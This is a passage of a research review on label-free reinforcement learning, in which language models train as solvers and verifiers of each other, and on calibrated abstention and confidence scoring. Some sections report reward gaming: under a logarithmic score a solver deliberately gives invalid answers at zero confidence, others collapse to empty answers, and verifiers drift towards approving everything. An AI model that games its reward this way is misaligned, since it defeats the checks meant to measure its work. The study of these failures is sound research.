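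A correct verdict receives a reward of 1, accepting a wrong answer receives −0.8, and rejecting a right one receives −0.3. Accepting an answer therefore gives the higher expected reward only if the answer has at least a 58% chance of being correct. This threshold doesn't protect against the consensus trap when the solver is confident, because the method accepts any answer with at least 60% of the votes. CoVerRL would check such an answer first.

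The table shows the average results for Qwen3-4B-Base on six benchmarks.

| Training | Right on one attempt (%) | Right at least once in 16 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 63.3 |
| TTRL | 32.7 | 51.3 |
| TTRL-CoCoV | 42.5 | 70.0 |
| Answer key | 45.6 | 70.2 |

TTRL slightly improved single attempts but made the answers much less varied, so the solver found a correct one less often in 16 attempts. TTRL-CoCoV avoided this loss and came close to the results of training with the answer key. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, TTRL-CoCoV averaged 44.4% on single attempts, compared with 50.6% for training with the answer key.

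Li and colleagues also tested a fixed verifier, which gave worse results than an updated one on all five benchmarks. On AIME 2025, single-attempt accuracy was 9.8% with the fixed verifier and 18.2% with the updated one, and accuracy within 16 attempts was 28.8% and 47.0% respectively. The fixed verifier's error rate rose above 35% as the solver changed, while the updated verifier became more accurate. These results support updating the verifier even when the labels are imperfect.

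But much of TTRL-CoCoV's gain came from a small length bonus meant to keep the solver's answers varied. On problems with a strong majority, the method gives this bonus to rewarded solutions that are unusually long or short. Averaged over five benchmarks, single-attempt accuracy was 42.3% with the full method, 37.0% without the bonus, and 35.8% without either the bonus or the verifier. The verifier alone therefore added only 1.2 points, and it lowered accuracy on two benchmarks. The comparison lacks a run with the bonus but no verifier, which would show how much the verifier adds to the full method.

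### Models that reward each other

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, August 2026) replaces the verifier with a second solver. Two models with separate weights answer the same problems, and each earns a reward for matching the other's majority answer. Repeating a mistake therefore doesn't make it more rewarding for a model unless the other model learns to make the same mistake.

The paper analyses a simplified case in which each solver gives either the right answer or a single wrong one. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that the two solvers are right on a problem. A solver that trains on its own majority answer ends up always right if its probability of being right starts above 0.5, and always wrong if it starts below. When two solvers train on each other's majority answers, both end up always right if p_A + p_B starts above 1, and always wrong if it starts below. For example, if one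 solver gives $75 for the jacket with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2, the sum is 1.1 and both learn the right price.

This makes it easier for both solvers to end up right, as Yang and colleagues emphasise, but also for both to end up wrong. With starting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the first solver would have learned $75 by itself, but the second pulls it towards $80. If all pairs of starting probabilities were equally likely, separate and joint training would both end with half of the answers right. Joint training therefore helps only if the solver that is more certain about a problem tends to be right.

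Models from different families seem well suited to this because their errors overlap less. Yang and colleagues compared pairs of untrained models on 500 MATH problems. When Qwen2.5-7B answered every problem twice, exactly one answer was right on 19.0% of problems, and the same wrong answer appeared twice on 5.2%. When Qwen2.5-7B was paired with Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 29.4% and 1.8%. This supports the argument that a separate model can catch more of a solver's mistakes, at least when the two come from different families.

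The table shows average percentage accuracy on seven benchmarks for Co-RL+, the strongest version. Co-RL+ pairs a Qwen model with a Llama model and gives one of them questions reworded by DeepSeek-R1, so a third model also contributes to the training data.

| Model | Untrained | TTRL | Co-RL+ | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
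| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Training two models takes about twice as much compute as training one, so Yang and colleagues also trained both members of each pair separately with TTRL and combined their answers. The pairs trained with Co-RL still scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher with the same number of samples. The reworded questions may add little, since Qwen2.5-7B reached 58.2% without them.

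A weaker model can also help a stronger one. Qwen2.5-7B reached 57.4% with Qwen2.5-3B as its partner, and 55.8% when the smaller model taught it but didn't learn from it in return. The benefit of letting both models learn resembles the advantage of updating a verifier, although each model here supplies only a majority answer and doesn't judge solutions.

### New information or better use of old knowledge

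DeepSeekMath-V2 received new information about correctness from experts who graded proofs and critiques. Automatic labels then extended the experts' standards to harder proofs, but they could record only faults that the models could already find and confirm. Wu and Raghunathan's self-trained verifier also received outside information, from reference solutions.

CoVerRL and TTRL-CoCoV had only unlabelled problems and the model's existing knowledge. Moya and colleagues' proof implies that the verdicts in a training record can't establish which accepted answers are right. This rules out a general guarantee, but a model may still improve because it doesn't consistently use facts it learned in pretraining. Before this training, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 63.3% of problems at least once in 16 attempts but only 31.3% on a single attempt, so it could improve greatly just by more often giving correct answers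 it can already produce. Li and colleagues say the original model's ability limits how far their method can go.

In Co-RL, each model gets new information from its partner, which learned from different data. But the pair gets no outside information about which answers are correct, so if both models tend to give the same wrong answer, training reinforces it.

For all four models, Co-RL+ also scored slightly higher than training with the answer key, but the other model's votes can't contain more information about correctness than the key does. For Qwen2.5-7B, the advantage came entirely from the 198 GPQA questions, and the model trained with the key did better on average over the other six benchmarks. Variation between runs or more varied training could explain such small differences.

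A more direct test of label-free training would start with problems on which the untrained model's most common answer is wrong, even across thousands of samples. Researchers could then count how many of these answers become right after training, and how many initially correct majority answers on other problems become wrong. Average accuracy can rise without any corrections if the model gives its existing majority answers more consistently.

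Even with a label-free method, developers may need a few labelled problems to decide when to stop training. In an experiment with three models, Yang and colleagues reported TTRL's result for one model from the best checkpoint before that model collapsed. Identifying that checkpoint requires correct answers.

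## Whether joint training improves calibrated abstention

A solver that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if the system withholds the answers most likely to be wrong. The solver can learn to write "I don't know", or it can always answer and the system can use a verifier's score to choose which answers to release. Joint training might help with either approach, because a model that practises solving and judging together could learn where it tends to make mistakes. It could also make abstention worse, for example if the verifier gradually starts giving wrong answers high scores.

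### Coverage, risk and calibration

Suppose a solver answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A verifier accepts 50 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones, and the system abstains on the other 42 questions. The system's coverage, the share of questions for which it releases an answer, is 58%. Of the 58 answers it releases, 50 are right, so their accuracy is 86% and their risk, the share that are wrong, is 14%.

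If the verifier becomes more permissive and accepts 25 wrong answers along with the same 50 right ones, coverage rises to 75% but accuracy on those answers falls to 67%, because all 17 extra answers are wrong.

Most verifiers give a score, so developers can set the minimum score at which the system answers. Each threshold gives one combination of coverage and risk, and together these form the risk–coverage curve. At full coverage the system releases every answer, so the risk is 40% whichever verifier is used. A good verifier keeps the risk low until coverage is high. The area under the curve (AURC) summarises this in one number, and lower is better.

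For a given set of answers, the curve depends only on how the verifier ranks them. If the permissive verifier has raised all its scores without changing the ranking, a higher threshold restores the original 58% coverage and 86% accuracy, but if it now scores the 17 extra wrong answers as highly as the right ones, no threshold can restore those figures. Drift towards approval is therefore fairly easy to correct with some labelled answers, unless the ranking has got worse too.

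Calibration concerns the scores themselves. A verifier is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right, and likewise for other scores. Researchers commonly use two measures:

- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, giving larger groups more weight.
- **The Brier score** is the average of (q − y)², where q is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confidence of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

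Abstention requires scores that rank right answers above wrong ones, and calibration also lets people read those scores as probabilities. If 60 of 100 answers are right, a verifier that scores every answer 0.6 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, but its scores don't help anyone decide which answers to withhold. On the same answers, a verifier that gives every right answer 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.98 separates them perfectly, yet its ECE is 0.39.

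### Accurate verdicts with misleading confidence

In the first example, the verifier correctly accepts 50 answers and correctly rejects 32, so 82% of its verdicts are right. Two verifiers could give exactly these verdicts with very different confidence that the answers are right:

| | Confidence in accepted answers | Confidence in rejected answers | Verdict accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
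| Verifier A | 0.86 | 0.24 | 82% | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Verifier B | 0.99 | 0.01 | 82% | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Someone who trusted verifier B's score of 0.99 would expect one error in a hundred released answers, but the real rate is about one in seven. Higher verdict accuracy therefore doesn't show that a verifier is well calibrated.

Many joint training methods don't reward the model for reporting uncertainty. If the model earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, it does best by choosing the likelier verdict, even if it assigns that verdict a probability of only 51%. V₁-PairRL gives no reward for a middling rating.

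RL^V's loss favours calibrated probabilities, but its training batches contain equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. If the solver is actually right 80% of the time, the odds that a solution is right are four times what the score implies, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.8. Balancing the batches needn't change how the scores rank solutions, but developers would have to correct the scores before using them as probabilities.

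### Teaching the solver to abstain

Ordinary RLVR usually gives 0 for a wrong answer and 0 for no answer, so a solver can only gain by guessing. A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ. If the solver is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p) = p(1 + λ) − λ.

The expected score for answering is above 0 only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 3, the solver should answer only if its chance of being right is above 0.75. At 0.7 it would lose 0.2 on average by answering, and at 0.8 it would gain 0.2. The rule is a version of one that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input.

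Chow's rule describes the best choice for a solver with an accurate estimate of its chance of being right on each question, but training may not produce such a solver. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school maths problems with four different penalties. Before training, the model answered 98% of held-out problems, and it was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered. At that accuracy, answering gives a positive average reward as long as the penalty λ is below 0.701/0.299, or 2.34.

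| λ | Chance of being right needed to answer | Problems answered after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.37 | 97% and 99% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 0.65 | 97% |
| 2.9 | 0.75 | 94% |
| 9.4 | 0.90 | 1% or less (two runs) |

The solver mostly learned to answer nearly everything or nearly nothing. With the largest penalty, it abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. With the two smallest penalties, it still answered most problems on which its success rate before training was below the threshold. At λ = 2.9 it was slightly selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of the eight attempts and on 1% of the rest.

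One likely reason is that "I don't know" is the same phrase on every problem, so an update that makes it more likely on one problem probably makes it more likely on others. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this kind of spillover in their other tasks.

Timing also matters because the solver improves at the problems while it is still answering them. At λ = 2.9, its initial accuracy was below the 75% needed to make answering worthwhile, but its accuracy on the problems it answered passed that threshold within 40 steps. At λ = 9.4, that accuracy reached only 77% to 80%, short of the required 90%, and the solver had stopped answering by step 80. The "race" in the title is between this improvement and the spread of the easier response.

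The paper's other experiments train models to give verdicts, so they apply directly to verifiers. In one, a model judges whether a program is correct. Tests can prove that a program is wrong but not that it is right, so the model earns a fixed reward for answering "correct" on any program, but earns a reward for "buggy" only if it also supplies an input on which the program fails. The payoff ratio in the table is the average reward for "buggy" on a faulty program, at the model's initial success rate, divided by the reward for "correct". The results come from a 3-billion-parameter coding model after 100 training steps, with one run per ratio.

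| Payoff ratio | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% |

At a ratio of 0.95 the model approved everything, and at 3 it rejected more than half of the correct programs. Neither reward helped it distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones well enough to be accurate on both.

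In a logic task, the model had to say whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. A small change in the reward abruptly changed how often it recognised conclusions that didn't follow. This rate fell to 0% in every run at a reward ratio of 0.80, but ended between 68% and 85% in all four runs at 0.95.

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous reward for the harder response and cutting it once the model has improved. On a harder version of the logic task, three runs with this schedule ended at 78% to 82%, while three that used the lower reward from the start ended at 20% to 47%. They didn't try the schedule on abstention, where it would mean starting with a small penalty and raising it later.

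Changing the reward for abstaining can also have almost no effect on coverage. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested TruthRL, a method that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a chosen reward for abstaining. By the same calculation as above, abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should make the solver answer only when its chance of being right is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. But average coverage across three models and three sets of factual questions was 55.4%, 55.8% and 55.4%.

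These studies used different models and tasks, so they don't conflict. A solver's coverage may barely respond to the reward over a wide range and then change sharply outside it. Either way, adjusting the reward doesn't reliably produce a particular coverage, and each attempt requires another training run.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A solver that only chooses between answering and abstaining learns at most whether its confidence is above one threshold. RLCR, or reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, trains the solver to state its confidence as a number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the solver write its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

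y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 earns −0.01.

If an answer is right with probability p and the solver states confidence q, the average penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This is smallest when q = p, so the solver does best by stating its confidence honestly. The penalty is then p(1 − p), and subtracting it from the average correctness reward of p leaves p². Since p² rises with p, the solver also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

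A logarithmic score also favours honest confidence, but it can make a bad answer more attractive than a good one. With honest confidence, the average reward is

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

This equals −0.19 when p is 0.5 and −0.30 when p is 0.2, but 0 when p is 0. A solver whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right therefore does better by writing something certain to be wrong and giving it a confidence of 0. The Explanatory Verifier also uses a logarithmic score, but it avoids this problem because it rates solutions it didn't write.

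Damani and colleagues demonstrated the failure in a toy task. The solver saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. Under the logarithmic score, it did so nearly every time, so its accuracy was 0% and its calibration was perfect. Under RLCR's squared penalty, its accuracy was 34.4% and its ECE was 0.02. The collapse didn't occur on real questions, where accuracy was 59.5% with the logarithmic score and 62.1% with RLCR.

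The correctness term is necessary. When the team continued training a finished solver on the squared penalty alone, it soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. This resembles the empty solution loop in V₁-PairRL.

For the main experiments, the team trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which were missing, and another copy on 15,000 maths problems. They compared RLCR with a plain RLVR solver, both when that solver stated its own confidence and when a separate classifier supplied it. They trained the classifier, another 7-billion-parameter model, on the RLVR solver's answers after the solver had finished training.

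Each cell in the table gives the AUC for ranking right answers above wrong ones, followed by the ECE.

| Test | RLVR, own confidence | RLVR, separate classifier | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, several-paragraph questions | 0.50 / 0.37 | 0.66 / 0.07 | 0.69 / 0.03 |
| Six other tasks, same models | 0.50 / 0.46 | 0.58 / 0.24 | 0.68 / 0.21 |
| Maths, after maths training | 0.47 / 0.26 | 0.78 / 0.10 | 0.67 / 0.10 |
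| Five other tasks, after maths training | 0.52 / 0.49 | 0.55 / 0.33 | 0.60 / 0.25 |

RLCR was almost as accurate as RLVR on the tasks used for training, and its stated confidence was far better calibrated. RLCR did better than the separate classifier on unfamiliar tasks, but on maths the classifier was much better at ranking answers and equally well calibrated.

RLCR matched the classifier's AUC of 0.78 on maths when the solver first trained on 500 example analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. However, this version's accuracy on non-maths tasks was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR. Much of the loss came from an odd tendency to put numbers in the answer field, and adding a line to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

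The comparison also can't isolate the effect of joint training, because the RLCR model writes an analysis before giving its confidence and the classifier doesn't. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on other tasks. It would be fairer to compare RLCR with a separate generative verifier trained with the squared penalty.

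Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of joint training. The team trained a finished RLVR solver further, applying the squared penalty only to the analysis and confidence, so the solver got no reward for changing its answers. On HotpotQA, the ECE was fairly good at 0.08, but the AUC was only 0.53. The model had apparently learned how often it was right without learning which answers were wrong. Damani and colleagues suggest that a finished solver may be a poor starting point, or that learning to solve and learning to state confidence help each other. The classifier's AUC of 0.66 shows that the solver's answers contained useful signs of error, so the poor result may just reflect a weak training method.

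RLCR's benefit varied with the model. On HotpotQA, it reduced the ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. Good calibration on a single task can also be a coincidence. The RLVR solver gave a confidence of 85% to 100% on everything, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where its accuracy was about 90%.

### Abstaining on a verifier's score

RL^V uses its verifier's score to decide whether the solver should reason for longer, and a similar threshold could decide whether to answer at all. Two studies from May 2026 tested how well a model's judgement supports abstention. Both used existing models without further training, so they don't test whether joint training helps, but their results show what makes a verifier's score useful.

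Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, had models choose an answer to a multiple-choice question and then judge whether it was right. The confidence score was the probability the model gave to "True" rather than "False". Phalod compared this score with two that need no second check, based on the average and the total log-probability of the chosen answer's tokens.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. "Coverage" is the largest share of questions the model can answer while getting at most 10% of those answers wrong.

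| Confidence score | ARC: AUC | ARC: coverage | TruthfulQA: AUC | TruthfulQA: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.56 | 0.9% | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Self-verification | 0.89 | 46.3% | 0.67 | 0.3% |
| Total log-probability | 0.75 | 33.4% | 0.74 | 11.8% |

On ARC, self-verification made abstention practical. On TruthfulQA, it ranked answers better than average log-probability did, but coverage at 10% error was still close to zero. A few mistakes near the top of the ranking can cause this even if the ranking is decent overall. The comparison with total log-probability is less direct because that method also chose some different answers, and choosing more accurate answers reduces risk at any coverage.

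For other models, self-verification sometimes did worse than chance. TinyLlama-1.1B had an AUC of 0.36 on TruthfulQA with the default prompt, so it tended to give its wrong answers more confidence than its right ones. Phalod also found cases in which self-verification ranked answers better than the average log-probability did but had a worse Brier score or ECE.

The other study gave the two roles to different models. In *Trust but Verify: Prover-Verifier Deliberation for Selective LLM Prediction* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), a solver defended its answer with three to five claims that could be checked separately. The verifier could accept the argument, reject it or challenge the weakest claim, and the solver could then reply or change its answer. The system released an answer only if the verifier accepted it and the solver had never changed it.

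With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the solver and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, the system answered 77% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and 84.2% of those answers were right. The solver's answers to the other questions, which the system withheld, were right about 30 percentage points less often. If the system had released every answer, its accuracy would have been roughly 77%, so abstaining on about a quarter of the questions raised it by around 7 points.

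GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4-mini as its verifier reached 97.6% accuracy at 43% coverage. This doesn't show that GPT-5.4-mini was the better verifier, because coverage was much lower and the solver was different too. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of expert knowledge, the verdicts of some weaker pairs no longer separated right answers from wrong ones, or even favoured the wrong ones. If a verifier lacks the knowledge to check an argument, its verdicts can't show when the system should abstain, however carefully the exchange is structured.

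### Joint and separate training at the same coverage

Zhang, Wang and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether a solver should learn to abstain while it learns to answer. They compared abstention training, in which one model learns both, with their method, TAPS. TAPS trains the solver only for accuracy, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A separate confidence score then determines which answers to release.

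A model trained to abstain has its own coverage, so the team set TAPS's threshold to answer the same share of questions and compared the risk. At a given coverage, one system can have a lower risk than another because its solver makes fewer mistakes or because it is better at choosing which answers to withhold. The paper separates these effects with the formula

risk = r₀/c − G_ans − G_dis (1 − c)/c.

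Here r₀ is the original solver's error rate on all questions and c is coverage. G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training corrects, divided by the number of answers released. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original solver got wrong.

In the example at the start of this section, r₀ is 0.40, c is 0.58, G_ans is 0 and G_dis is 32/42, so the risk is 14%. If training had also corrected three of the eight wrong answers that the system released, G_ans would be 3/58 and the risk would fall to 9%. The system would look better at abstaining even though it withheld the same questions.

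TruthRL's lower risk seems to have come from answering better rather than from choosing better when to abstain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared it with the original solver plus semantic entropy, a confidence score that measures how much the meaning of several sampled answers varies. On average, the original solver was wrong on 84.3% of the questions TruthRL withheld, compared with 84.6% of those withheld using semantic entropy. The figure was only 59.5% for a simpler confidence score based on log-probabilities, so a comparison with that score alone would have made TruthRL look much better at knowing when to abstain.

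In the next table, the separate confidence score comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads the solver's internal activations and is trained on answers labelled right or wrong. R-Tuning trains a model on examples of when to say "I don't know", and UCPO is a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. Each figure is the average risk over three models and three sets of factual questions, and the systems in each row have the same coverage.

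| Abstention training | Its own risk (%) | Original solver with probe (%) | TAPS with probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL, average of three rewards | 27.4 | 31.4 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

TAPS did better on average than all three methods, but its lead over TruthRL was small and uneven. It had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons. On Qwen3-8B its average risk was 5.1 points lower, but on the other two models it was 0.3 points higher. The results show that separate training can match a good method of joint training, but not that it is better.

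TAPS has a clearer advantage in flexibility, because changing its threshold produces a full risk–coverage curve from one trained solver. Developers can add a confidence score to a model that has learned to abstain, but this only lets them withhold more answers, since the model produced no answer to the questions it declined.

Even a separate confidence score had to be updated when the solver changed. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for accuracy often made its log-probabilities and its judgements of its own answers less useful for ranking. Probes stayed comparatively reliable because they were refitted to each trained solver. This agrees with earlier evidence that a verifier benefits from training on the current solver's outputs.

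The tests used factual questions without access to documents, where an answer often depends on whether the model remembers a fact. Errors in a long mathematical argument could be easier or harder for a jointly trained verifier to detect. The paper also didn't test RLCR, although the score from a solver trained that way can be thresholded as easily as a probe's.

None of the studies in this section compares a jointly trained verifier with a separate one at matched coverage. TAPS makes that comparison for solvers that learn to abstain, and RLCR compares its solver with a classifier on ranking and calibration. Together they suggest that joint training can make a solver's stated confidence much better calibrated, but they give no consistent evidence that it improves abstention more than a well-trained separate score would.

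### Choosing a threshold that stays valid

A developer who needs to limit errors can choose a threshold and then test it on fresh labelled questions. If n released answers include a share r of wrong ones, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality says with 95% confidence that the true risk is at most

r + √(ln 20 / 2n).

With 50 errors in 1,000 released answers, the true risk is at most about 9%. With 5 errors in 100, the limit is about 17%, so a strict guarantee takes a lot of labels. The guarantee holds even if the verifier isn't calibrated, but if the verifier ranks answers badly, the developer will have to accept low coverage to get a low risk.

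The bound holds only if later questions come from the same source as the test questions. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR's expected calibration error was 0.03 on that task but 0.21 on the six others. A threshold that was safe on HotpotQA could therefore release far more wrong answers on the other tasks.

The guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same but the solver changes. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to the original model in their logic task, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had learned to say that almost every conclusion followed from the rules. The probe's scores still separated questions whose conclusions followed from those whose conclusions didn't, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99. But the scores had shifted, so at the original threshold the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of the questions whose conclusions didn't follow. A new threshold could have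 corrected most of those errors, but finding it would have required fresh labels.

Developers therefore need to set the threshold after both models have finished training, and retest it if the solver is trained further, even when the verifier is separate and fixed.
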